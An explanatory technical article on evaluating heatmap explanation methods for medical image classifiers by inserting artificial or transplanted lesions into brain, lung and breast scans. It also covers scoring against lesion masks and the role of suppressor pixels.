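# Inserting artificial lesions into medical scans to test whether explanation methods find the pathology

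## What the test is for and how it runs

An inserted lesion is an artificial or transplanted abnormality that an experimenter places in a medical scan. Researchers use inserted lesions to test explanation methods, which score each part of an image for its importance to an AI model's output. The scores form a heatmap, which software usually displays as a colored layer over the scan. If the model's output depends on the inserted lesion, a good heatmap should mark the lesion. The experimenter knows which pixels the lesion occupies, so a computer can check whether the heatmap marks them.

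### Classifiers and heatmaps

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "tumor" and "no tumor". The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, and *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one. Its first layer slides small filters over the image, sets negative responses to zero and keeps the strongest response in each neighborhood. Later layers process the previous layer's output in much the same way, and the last few turn the result into probabilities. The filters are set by training rather than by a programmer. Training adjusts them over a large set of labeled images until the right labels get high probabilities. An engineer can read every number in the finished network and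 still be unable to say why it classified a particular scan as a tumor.

Heatmaps are supposed to fill that gap by explaining one prediction at a time. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines the explanation of a prediction as a list of numbers $e_1, \dots, e_D$, one for each of the image's $D$ features (in a scan, its pixels), where $e_j$ estimates how important feature $j$ was to that prediction. Some methods give signed scores. In the tissue-slide heatmaps of *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, red pixels count toward a class and blue pixels count against it. Color conventions vary between systems. *Deep Learning-Based Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2025), a validation study from Thailand, describes a system that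 overlays heatmaps on the mammogram to show users where suspicious lesions may lie, with blue marking a benign lesion.

### How explanation methods compute the scores

The simplest explanation methods use gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. The heatmap shows the size of the derivative at each pixel, and a large derivative means that a small change in that pixel's brightness would change the score a lot.

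A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of the actual image, and it can be zero at a pixel that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ (often all black) to the real image $x$ and accumulates the gradients of the model's output $F$ along the way:

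$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel in a scan always scores zero, even if its darkness is the abnormality.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives a basic rule in which each neuron divides its share of the score among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed, and the total stays the same at every layer. The paper defines the method as a set of constraints, so several rules that produce different heatmaps share the name.

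Class activation maps draw on the last convolutional layer, whose filters respond to large, meaningful parts of an image. The original version worked only for networks with a particular final stage. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method without that restriction. The method weights each filter's response map by the average gradient of the class score, adds the maps up and discards negative values. The result is coarse because a typical network reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the map cannot sharply outline a lesion smaller than that.

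Occlusion needs no access to the network's internal workings. Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the top prediction changed from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball" because the photograph also showed the dog's ball.

Local surrogate models also use only the original model's inputs and outputs. The best known is LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, grays out random selections of them and records the model's output for each altered image. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to images closer to the original, and uses each patch's coefficient as its score.

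### Why a plausible heatmap may be wrong

Two explanation methods can give different heatmaps for the same scan and the same model, and for a real scan there is nothing to check them against. Yang and Kim (2019) describe this difficulty in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*: "we do not know which input features are in fact important to a model."

A doctor can't tell by looking at a heatmap whether it shows what the model relied on. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumor also has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on them will learn to rely on the cross. A heatmap that marks the cross is then correct, but a doctor will think it is wrong. A heatmap that marks the tumor is more worrying, because it reassures the doctor while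 the model is still relying on the cross.

There is good evidence that a heatmap can look convincing and have little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the heatmaps. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that drops negative values during the backward pass, gave nearly the same heatmap for the randomized network as for the trained one. An edge detector, which involves no model, produced strikingly similar pictures.

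The problem also occurs in ordinary medical research. *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (2025) presents heatmaps for a classifier of brain scans and warns that they may partly reflect preprocessing steps, such as digitally removing the skull, which the heatmaps alone cannot confirm or rule out.

Many researchers have tried to score heatmaps without a correct answer to compare them with, for instance by masking parts of the image and recording how the model's output changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 metrics for explanations. Domeniconi and colleagues built a meaningless map, with the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels, and it scored about as well as real heatmaps on two such metrics. Sundararajan and colleagues reported a related problem in 2017, when they could not think of an experiment that would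 distinguish a bad explanation from a bad model or from the side effects of altering the image.

The remaining tests have a correct answer, which in medical imaging usually comes from one of two sources. The first is an expert mask, an outline or box that a radiologist draws around a real lesion, as in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). A mask has the great advantage of marking real disease, but it records where the disease is, and the model may have used something else. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) raises this objection to all tests that compare heatmaps with objects in real photographs, and gives the example of a classifier that reported a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape.

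An experimenter who inserts the lesions can make them the only part of the scan that predicts the label. A model that then predicts the label reliably must be using the lesions. But the test is less realistic than one on real disease. An explanation method may do well on a few distinct spots and badly on a disease that is faint or spread through an organ, and the insertion may leave traces that no real lesion has.

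### One brain slice through the test

Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) ran an easy-to-follow version of the test in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*.

The test starts with a healthy scan, called the background scan. It must be healthy because the heatmap could correctly mark a real lesion, and the scoring would count that as an error. The researchers used brain scans of adults aged 22 to 37 from the Human Connectome Project, a research collection of brain images. They cut each scan into flat slices, dropped those that were mostly empty and brought the rest to 270 by 270 pixels.

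In step two they inserted three to five artificial lesions at random places inside the brain in each slice. The lesions in a slice were either all compact and roundish or all irregular. They are bright spots that imitate white matter hyperintensities, small bright areas that are common in aging brains. Drawing the same spots on a black image gives the lesion mask, which marks the pixels they occupy.

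The third step is to train a model to tell regular lesions from irregular ones. Each slice was labeled with the type of lesion it contained. In both classes, the lesions were placed at random on a healthy background, so only the lesions themselves carried information about the label. All the networks reached accuracies above 90% except those with the least retraining on this task.

An experimenter can also skip the training and run the test on a finished model. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) reports such a test on a model that outlines lesions instead of assigning a label. In *MAM-E* (2023), a study of synthetic mammograms, the researchers painted an artificial lesion into a healthy breast image and computed three heatmaps for a classifier of benign and malignant lesions. They did this to test the lesion, reasoning that the heatmaps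 would mark it if it resembled real ones closely enough. One image cannot test both the lesion and the heatmap, because the experimenter has to assume that one is reliable to test the other.

In step four, Oliveira and colleagues ran the trained network on slices that were not in its training data and applied each explanation method to its outputs. Each method produced a 270 by 270 heatmap of scores for each slice, and the researchers kept only the scores' absolute values.

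Step five compares the heatmap with the lesion mask. If the lesions cover $n$ pixels, the top-n precision is the share of the heatmap's $n$ highest-scoring pixels that lies inside the lesions. For example, if the lesions cover 400 pixels in total and 300 of the top 400 pixels lie inside them, the precision is 0.75. Oliveira and colleagues also computed the top-n precision for null baselines, which are maps made without a trained model. These were the output of two edge filters and the heatmaps of an untrained network.

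A pass means that, for this model and this kind of lesion, the method gave its highest scores to the pixels that determine the label. This is weak evidence unless the null baselines do clearly worse, because even an edge filter gives high scores to a bright spot with a distinct border. A pass also does not guarantee that the method works on real disease.

A fail is harder to interpret. If the classifier got the slice wrong, the heatmap may accurately show what led to the wrong answer, which is why Oliveira and colleagues scored only slices that all their models had classified correctly. Even when the classifier is right, the explanation method may not be at fault. One clear lesion may be enough to decide the label, and the network may then ignore the other three. Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017) had already warned in *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs* that classifiers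 can neglect redundant evidence in this way, with multiple lesions as their example. The network may also use suppressors, background pixels that carry no information about the label by themselves but help it remove noise from the lesion. Neither possibility explains why a method would miss every lesion in slice after slice while the classifier keeps answering correctly, because only the lesions carry information about the label.

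### Where the test came from

Researchers tested explanation methods on synthetic images before they began inserting artificial lesions into scans. In 2015, Bach and colleagues tried their method on images of geometric shapes. In 2017, Baumgartner and colleagues, who were interested in medical images, used artificial images in which squares represented the effects of a disease. Yang and Kim pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes, then trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. An explanation method should give a dog higher importance scores for the object classifier than for the scene classifier, even if nobody knows the dog's exact importance to either.

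Around 2020, several groups built tests with a correct answer for every pixel. Arras and colleagues paired rendered scenes of simple solids with questions that determined which object the heatmap should mark. *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks* (2020) used small squares of activity in a simplified picture of a brain. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, drew cartoon cells of nine types. Their correct heatmaps gave the body of a cell a value of 0.4 and its distinguishing feature, such as a bar across the middle, 0.9, to separate finding the cell from finding the feature that identifies its type.

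*Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types* (Budding, Eitel and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to brain scans, placing small round lesions on computer-generated noise and on real brain slices. One class of images had lesions and the other had none. A 2024 study by Oliveira and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, put lesions in both classes, so a model could no longer label the images correctly just by detecting a bright spot.

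*Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (2022) also added a simulated disease effect to healthy scans to check heatmaps of Alzheimer's disease, using 10,000 images from one person and 10,000 from 250 people. *EXACT* (2024) included the brain slices with regular and irregular lesions in a general platform for comparing explanation methods. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reused the slices, reduced to 128 by 128 pixels.

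## How an artificial lesion is put into a scan

To insert a lesion, an experimenter chooses its shape, its position and how to combine its pixel values with those of the background scan. Multiplying the two sets of values keeps the tissue's texture visible inside the lesion, while overwriting the scan's values erases it. The surrounding tissue can act as a suppressor, helping a network remove noise from the lesion, only if some tissue still shows through.

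### Round spots on noise and on brain slices

Budding and colleagues used a simple recipe. Their images measured 140 by 192 pixels, with brightness scaled to between 0 and 1, and every image in the lesion class had two round spots, each 10 pixels across. The spots got their profile from a Hamming window, a bell-shaped curve that engineers use to fade a signal in and out. Over $N$ points, numbered from 0, the height of the curve at point $n$ is

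$$w(n) = 0.54 - 0.46\cos\left(\frac{2\pi n}{N-1}\right)$$

The curve rises from 0.08 at its ends to 1 in the middle, so a spot is strongest at its center and fades toward its border.

The researchers multiplied each background by a map of the lesions, which had "30% intensity". They compared the heatmaps with the inverted map, so the map was probably 1 outside the lesions and lower inside them, which would make the lesions dark. If the map falls to 0.7 at the center of a lesion, tissue with a brightness of 0.8 drops to 0.56, and tissue with a brightness of 0.2 drops to 0.14. The change is four times as large in the bright tissue, so the same lesion is much harder to see in a dark part of the brain.

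Budding and colleagues also put the lesions on Perlin noise, a cloudy texture, which they trimmed to the outline of a brain. The lesions were at the same positions as on the brain slices, so any difference between the heatmaps came from the background or from the network trained on it. Several explanation methods did clearly better on one background than on the other. All the lesions lay in the upper half of the image, so a heatmap that favored this half for any reason would beat a random one.

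### Shapes cut from smoothed noise

Oliveira and colleagues chose to distinguish round lesions from elongated ones, though they concede that this distinction has no direct physiological basis. Separating healthy brains from brains with lesions would have been closer to medical practice, but they point out that a correct heatmap for a healthy brain would be hard to define.

They made the shapes from random noise:

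1. They blurred a 256 by 256 pixel noise image with a Gaussian filter (radius 2 pixels), which left soft light and dark patches.
2. They turned the patches black and white with Otsu's method, which picks the brightness threshold that best separates the pixels into a light group and a dark group.
3. They eroded the white areas, which strips pixels from the borders, and then applied an opening, which removes specks and thin bridges. A second erosion made the shapes more irregular.
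4. They treated each connected white area as a candidate lesion and kept or discarded it according to its compactness.
5. They added a margin of 2 pixels around each remaining shape and softened its border with a weaker blur (radius 0.75 pixels).

Compactness compares a shape's area $A$ with its perimeter $p$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, which reused the recipe, gives the formula:

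$$c = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

A circle has the highest possible value of $c$, which is 1. With a radius of 5 pixels, its area is 78.5 and its perimeter 31.4, so $c = 4\pi \times 78.5 / 31.4^2 \approx 1$. A rectangle 20 pixels long and 2 pixels wide has an area of 40 and a perimeter of 44, so $c = 4\pi \times 40 / 44^2 \approx 0.26$.

Oliveira and colleagues counted shapes with values above 0.8 as regular and those below 0.4 as irregular, and dropped everything in between. A square has a value of 0.79, just too low to count as regular. A rectangle has to be almost six times as long as it is wide to count as irregular, but a ragged outline also lowers the value because it lengthens the perimeter without adding area. Irregular shapes were rarer, so the number of irregular shapes the researchers needed determined the number of noise images.

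Compactness does not depend on size, so selecting lesions by compactness does not guarantee that regular and irregular lesions cover the same area. A network might therefore distinguish them partly by area. The lesion mask would still be the correct explanation, since area is also a property of the lesion.

The researchers then placed the three to five lesions in each slice without overlap. A weight of 0.5 set the lesions' brightness, and a higher weight would have made them whiter and the task easier. They write that they multiplied the lesion image with the scan, pixel by pixel. A plain product can't be the whole operation, because the lesion image is zero outside the lesions and the rest of the brain would turn black. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* describes a blend instead, where $B$ is the background, $L$ the lesion mask and $X$ the result:

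$$X = B(1 - L) + 0.5L$$

In the middle of a lesion, $L$ is 1 and the resulting brightness is 0.5, whatever the tissue's original brightness. On a soft border with $L = 0.4$, tissue with a brightness of 0.3 becomes $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.38$.

The difference between the two descriptions matters because Oliveira and colleagues argue that background pixels can act as suppressors in their images. Under the blend, tissue shows through only at the lesion's soft borders, so suppressors have a much smaller role. A blended lesion would also be darker than the brightest tissue, since brightness in the slices reached 0.7. Anyone drawing conclusions about suppressors from this dataset should check the published code first.

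The background scans are real and there are many of them: 1,006 people supplied about 41,500 slices.

### Spheres in the lung

The values in a CT scan record how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units (HU), with water at 0 and air at about −1,000. *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?* (Koser, Kirscher and colleagues, 2026) used this scale to insert lung nodules, which are small round growths, with a known density. The study tested models that answer questions about a scan in words, and it measured changes in the answers instead of computing heatmaps. The same insertion method would work just as well for testing heatmaps.

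The researchers resampled 55 chest CTs without known chest disease to voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 1.5 mm, then inserted artificial nodules. Each nodule was a sphere with a soft edge of 0.5 mm. Its diameter was 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 or 30 mm, and its density ranged from −700 HU, a faint haze, to +20 HU, solid tissue. The researchers blurred the sphere to imitate a scanner's limited sharpness and added noise that matched the surrounding lung. Without these steps, the sphere would be smoother and sharper than anything a scanner produces, and a model could react to the editing. All combinations of size, density and side of the chest gave 48 altered scans per patient.

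A 3 mm nodule fills about 4 voxels and a 20 mm nodule about 1,240, so a coarse heatmap can't outline the smallest nodules even if the model detects them.

For the 12 mm and 20 mm nodules, Koser and colleagues also made a sham edit, which added the same noise to the same region but did not change the density. In a heatmap test, a sham would show whether a method marks the nodule or only the traces of the editing. They also compared their nodules with 33 real ones. Density and texture matched, but the real nodules had wider edges (3.5 mm, against 2.2 mm for the artificial ones), so the team made a second set of solid nodules with a softer edge.

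They also inserted two findings that have no compact shape. For a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), they filled the lowest part of one side of the chest with 50 to 1,000 ml of fluid at 10 HU. For a pneumothorax (air around the lung), they replaced the highest part of one lung with air behind a thin line. Real effusions often come with partly collapsed lung tissue, which the artificial ones lack. If a model relies on the collapsed tissue to recognize an effusion, a test with artificial effusions will not reveal that reliance.

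### Simulated calcifications in the breast

A mammogram is harder to edit convincingly because it is a flat projection of a three-dimensional breast. Van Camp, Beuque and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic data of simulated microcalcification clusters*, therefore built their lesions in three dimensions and simulated the projection. Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits, and clusters of them can be a sign of cancer. The team made 250 benign and 250 malignant clusters, each 2.25 to 6 mm across with 8 to 32 deposits. The malignant clusters had more deposits on average (22.5 against 11.8), and their deposits were less regular, as earlier studies had found in patients.

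The backgrounds came from contrast-enhanced mammography, in which the patient receives an iodine-based contrast agent and the machine takes a low-energy and a high-energy X-ray image. Subtracting one from the other gives a recombined image in which tissue that takes up iodine stands out. Calcifications take up very little iodine, so the researchers inserted them only into the low-energy image.

A simulation program calculated the shadow each cluster would cast, using the machine's configuration, the X-ray spectrum, breast thickness and the material's absorption. The researchers adjusted this shadow for the processing that prepares a mammogram for display, then multiplied the background by it. Multiplication is suitable because a piece of material lets through a fixed fraction of the X-rays that reach it.

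The program found the ten regions of the breast with the highest skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution of brightness is. Radiologists had indicated that clusters are more typical in such regions. A person then picked one of the ten, avoiding places such as the edge of the breast. A mammogram usually includes two views, so the team also matched the cluster's position and rotation between them. Radiologists could not tell real from simulated clusters when they saw only one view, but the match between two views was less convincing.

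Van Camp and colleagues then used the clusters to find out what a detector had learned. They trained it on 192 images, each with its own simulated malignant cluster. After 100 passes through the data, it found 88% of the clusters in a sample of 16 training images. When they put new clusters at the same places in those 16 images, it still found 75%. When they put the old clusters into 16 new images, it found none, because it had memorized the backgrounds and the clusters' positions.

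The sample is only sixteen images, but a drop from 88% to zero is unlikely to be due to chance. An accurate heatmap for those training images would have marked the background, and would have been scored as wrong against the lesion mask. A heatmap test therefore needs new backgrounds on which the model still gives correct answers. This detector would have been unsuitable for such a test because it found only 17% of the clusters in its validation images.

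### Transplanted lesions

Transplanting a real lesion avoids the need to model its shape or texture. Koser and colleagues took 30 real nodules from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest CTs with radiologists' markings. They used each donor's largest nodule if it was 8 to 30 mm across, contained no calcium and had mostly air-filled lung around it. They cut out each nodule along an outline based on the markings of at least three radiologists, resampled it to 1.5 mm voxels and matched its values to the recipient's lung. They then pasted it with a soft margin into both sides of all 55 backgrounds, for 3,300 combinations of nodule, patient and side. They made the sham edit by pasting in healthy lung from the donor with the same outline, so that it had the same kind of seam.

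The experimenter knows exactly which voxels have changed, but radiologists still have to judge where the lesion's border lies within the pasted patch. Inserting lesions was supposed to avoid relying on their opinion. The selection also leaves out nodules that touch the chest wall, which are difficult to transplant because a piece of the wall would come with them.

Researchers have used similar techniques on brain scans for years, mostly to train or test software that outlines or removes lesions. *MSRepaint* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods used for multiple sclerosis lesions. Some researchers drew spheroids by hand in an image editor. Others laid the outlines of real lesions over healthy brains and filled them with random brightness values. A third method copies the ratio of lesion brightness to healthy tissue brightness. If a patient's lesion is 1.5 times as bright as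 healthy tissue, a healthy volunteer's tissue at the same place becomes 1.5 times as bright. This keeps some of the volunteer's tissue texture, which a pasted lesion covers.

CarveMix cuts out a region of variable size around a lesion, adjusts its brightness to match the new scan, and pastes it in. For large lesions it also deforms the surrounding brain, since a large lesion pushes tissue aside. This makes the scan more realistic but complicates a heatmap test, because a model could reasonably use the displaced tissue, which lies outside the lesion, as a sign that the lesion is there.

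Trained generators, such as the one in *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026), create lesion-like content in a real scan at a known place.

### Images drawn entirely by computer

An experimenter who draws the whole image also controls the background and needs no patients. Tjoa and Guan drew their cartoon cells with simple formulas. In a round cell with radius $r$ and border thickness $t$, pixels between $r - t$ and $r$ from the center belong to the border, and pixels closer to the center belong to the body. Adding noise to the distances makes the outlines irregular. They used three kinds of background and added a tenth class for images without a cell.

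They sorted each heatmap's scores into five bands: distinguishing feature, cell body, background and two negative bands. In one setting, on a scale from −1 to 1, a score above 0.5 counted as "feature" and a score between 0.3 and 0.5 as "body". A pixel in the cell was correct only if its score fell into the right band. Because the result depends on the thresholds, they repeated the scoring with a series of lower ones and reported the average and the best result.

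They ran eight explanation methods on three networks, which classified 95% to 99% of the images correctly. Recall, roughly the share of the cell's pixels that a heatmap marks, was generally low. Most heatmaps were grainy and traced the edges of the cell but left its body blank. Plain gradients on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, had the highest average recall because they produced a diffuse halo around the cell. Deconvolution, which projects a network's activity back to the pixels, also had fairly high recall, but this was because it covered the image with a grid of artifacts. DeepLift, which compares a network's activity with its activity for a reference image, gave negative scores to parts of the correct region. Its recall would have been much better if the researchers had ignored the signs of the scores.

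The low recall is not entirely due to flaws in the methods. A network can recognize a cell with a bar by the bar alone, in which case a heatmap that leaves the cell body blank may be accurate. Tjoa and Guan acknowledge that their correct heatmaps involve human judgment. The artifacts and the unexplained negative scores are stronger evidence against the methods, because they would be a problem under almost any definition of a correct heatmap.

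*A Dataset Generation Framework for Evaluating Megapixel Image Classifiers and Their Explanations* (Machiraju, Plevritis and Mallick, 2022) deals with very large images, such as microscope slides of tissue. Software usually cuts these into patches and gives every patch the label of the whole image, even if the patch shows no disease. The paper's generator, MISO, draws grayscale images in six scenarios, with about 100 training and 100 test images in each. The classes differ in brightness in three scenarios and in overall shape in another, while one scenario contrasts solid shapes with mosaics of smaller copies of them. The remaining scenario, which is the closest to an inserted lesion, hides black disks in white shapes. A seventh dataset uses the outlines of real cells from 184 images of two types of lung cancer.

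The researchers compared VGG-19, a standard convolutional network, with a version that has attention modules, which give more weight to some parts of a patch than to others. They scored the heatmaps with an F-measure, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. VGG-19 scored 0.475 on the easiest of the seven datasets and exactly 0 on the other six. The attention network scored between 0.35 and 0.69 on all seven.

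Attention's win is less decisive than it looks, partly because the zeros depend heavily on the threshold. A patch counted as marked only if its score was more than twice the average of its heatmap, so a fairly even heatmap came out blank. Before thresholding, the average errors of the two networks were almost the same (0.394 and 0.391 in the scenario with different overall shapes). The attention network also had two kinds of heatmap, and the comparison used the better one. In several scenarios, VGG-19 classified patches at close to chance level, so no explanation method could have found good reasons for its predictions. Machiraju and colleagues acknowledge that they measured plausibility, meaning agreement with what a person would mark, and that the six drawn scenarios lack realism.

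*FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) lets the experimenter choose the rule that connects a lesion's appearance with the diagnosis. The program draws an abstract lung nodule from six attributes: roundness, spikes (spiculation), edge sharpness, size, brightness and the presence of an internal structure. The rule combines these into a diagnosis from 1 to 5, and it can be conditional. In one version, a nodule without an internal structure gets a higher score if it is oval and a lower score if it is round, and the reverse is true for a nodule with one.

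The program also produces a separate mask for each attribute. The mask for spiculation covers the spikes, and the mask for edge sharpness is a ring around the border. Researchers can use these masks to test whether a heatmap marks the relevant part of the nodule, instead of only whether it marks the nodule, as they would with a single lesion mask.

Gallée and colleagues trained five models and changed one attribute at a time, keeping the rest of the image the same. Most attributes had about the right effect. Raising spiculation from its lowest to its highest value should have raised the diagnosis score by 1.4 on average, and it rose by 1.63 in HierViT, a model that predicts attributes along with the diagnosis. But the models learned the conditional rule only for nodules without an internal structure. This failure was hard to detect from accuracy, since all five models scored above 95% with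 1,800 training images. The accuracy measure was lenient because it counted answers one step off on the five-point scale as correct.

HierViT also produces an attention heatmap for each attribute. These heatmaps followed the general outline of the nodule and matched the attribute masks poorly. The comparison was visual, with no numerical measure, so it is only suggestive. Still, although the model predicted the attributes well, its heatmaps did not show which part of the nodule it had used for each one.

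The paper also proposes a Trust Index to compare how well a model predicts the diagnosis ($P$) with how well it predicts the attributes on average ($\bar{A}$):

$$TI = P - \frac{\bar{A}}{P}$$

A value near zero is supposed to be good, a positive value means the model gets diagnoses right without having learned the attributes, and a negative value means the reverse. A concept bottleneck model, which predicts the attributes and then derives the diagnosis from them, had an index of −1.34 with 100 training images and −0.08 with 1,800. A value far from zero indicates a problem, but a value near zero doesn't guarantee that the model is good. A model with $P = 0.7$ and $\bar{A} = 0.49$ also gets exactly zero, although it is bad at both tasks.

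Gallée and colleagues did not intend the nodules to be medically valid, and they warn that results do not transfer directly to real scans. A drawn nodule has no blood vessels running into it and no ribs or scars nearby that a model could confuse with it.

### Control, cost and anatomy

| Recipe | What the experimenter controls | What it requires | Anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round spots | Position, size, contrast | Healthy scans and a short program | Real background, generic lesion |
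| Shapes from noise | Position, number, roundness, contrast | Healthy scans and many candidate shapes | Real background, lesion classes without medical meaning |
| Spheres in CT | Position, size, density, edge, noise | Healthy CTs and matched blur and noise | Real background, idealized lesion without side effects |
| Simulated calcifications | Three-dimensional form, number, position | A model of the imaging system and some manual work | Real background, lesion based on measured properties |
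| Transplants | Position and recipient | Radiologists' outlines and careful matching | Real background and real lesion, in the wrong patient |
| Drawn images | Everything, including the diagnostic rule | A program and no patient data | None |

Transplanted lesions are the most realistic but give the experimenter the least control. Testing how small a nodule can be before a heatmap misses it requires the same nodule in several sizes, which spheres can provide but donor scans cannot. Trained generators may eventually offer both realism and control, but they can require a lot of data and computing time. Zhang and colleagues report that one model for filling in lesions was trained on thousands of brain scans and took about an hour per scan on their hardware.

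All the hand-built recipes can make the test too easy. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that visually conspicuous artificial lesions may inflate the scores of explanation methods. Lowering the lesion's contrast can counter this. In most of these recipes that means changing one number, but with a transplant it means altering the real lesion.

For most purposes, the sensible choice is to insert hand-built lesions into real scans at several levels of contrast and use a smaller set of transplanted real lesions as a check. Koser and colleagues took a similar approach, inserting both spheres and real nodules into scans of the same 55 patients. Drawn images are better for questions about the diagnostic rule, because the experimenter never fully knows the rule for a real scan.

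## What counts as a correct heatmap

A lesion mask records which pixels the experimenter changed, while a heatmap should show which pixels the model relied on. The two sets may differ even if the model is accurate and the explanation method works perfectly, for example because the model compares the lesion with the healthy tissue next to it. Researchers disagree about whether a heatmap that marks this tissue is correct, and the answer depends on what the heatmap is for.

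### Lesion against no lesion, or one shape against another

The obvious task is to tell scans with a lesion from scans without one, as in the 2021 study by Budding and colleagues, but only the scans with a lesion have a region for the heatmap to mark. When the model correctly classifies a scan as healthy, one could argue that the correct heatmap is blank because there is no lesion, or that it covers the whole brain evenly because a lesion anywhere would have changed the answer.

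The absence of a feature from a particular place can also be good evidence. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine photographs with a watermark on the top edge in one class and on the bottom edge in the other. A model could recognize the second class from the clean top edge alone, and a heatmap that marks that edge would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept marks in any region that the experimenter might have altered in either class.

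Accepting heatmaps that highlight any place where the inserted feature could appear works for watermarks at fixed places. If lesions can appear anywhere in the brain, the accepted region is the whole brain, and any heatmap confined to it passes. Scoring only the scans with lesions avoids this problem but leaves the heatmaps for "healthy" answers unchecked.

Oliveira and colleagues avoided the problem by putting lesions in every scan, so that there is always a mask. But their classes, round and elongated, have no clinical meaning, and telling them apart requires different evidence from detecting a lesion. Detection depends on how a lesion contrasts with the tissue, while classifying its shape depends on the outline, so an explanation method could do well on one task and badly on the other. The absence of a lesion can also still be evidence, because healthy pixels just beyond the border of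 a round lesion indicate that it isn't elongated, and those pixels lie outside the mask.

### A healthy pixel with a large weight

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyze an example with two features that is easy to translate into pixels. Suppose pixel A is at the place where a lesion may appear, and pixel B is in healthy tissue nearby. Both record the brightness of the patient's tissue, which varies from scan to scan. A lesion adds 10 units to A and nothing to B. Four equally common kinds of scan are enough to show what happens:

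| Tissue brightness | Lesion | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | no | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 30 | yes | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 60 | no | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 60 | yes | 70 | 60 | 10 |

B alone can't be used to detect lesions, because it is 30 or 60 equally often with and without one. A alone does better, but even the best cutoff on A gets one of the four scans wrong, because a lesion in dark tissue (40) is darker than healthy bright tissue (60). The difference A − B classifies all four correctly. The best linear model therefore gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1, which makes B a suppressor.

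The gradient of this model has the same size at both pixels. For the last scan in the table, integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline give A a score of +70 and B a score of −60, which add up to the output of 10. For the healthy scan above it, the scores are +60 and −60, so the heatmap has two strong marks even though the scan contains no lesion.

If B recorded the tissue at half strength (15 or 30), the best model would compute A − 2B, which gives B a larger weight than A. The lesion mask contains only pixel A, but B has the largest absolute gradient, so the top-n precision would be zero even though the model never makes a mistake.

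In practice two pixels share only part of their noise. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the two pixels and a correlation of $c$, the weights of the best model in Wilming and colleagues' example are

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \left(1 + \left(\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\right)^2\right)^{-1/2}$$

where $\alpha$ only fixes the overall scale. With $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. The suppressor's weight vanishes only if the noise in the two pixels is uncorrelated.

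The paper derives the scores that many explanation methods give for such a model. Gradients, LIME and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a nonzero score. The pattern method, which scores each pixel by its covariance with the model's output, gives it zero. In the table, the covariance is 25 for A and 0 for B.

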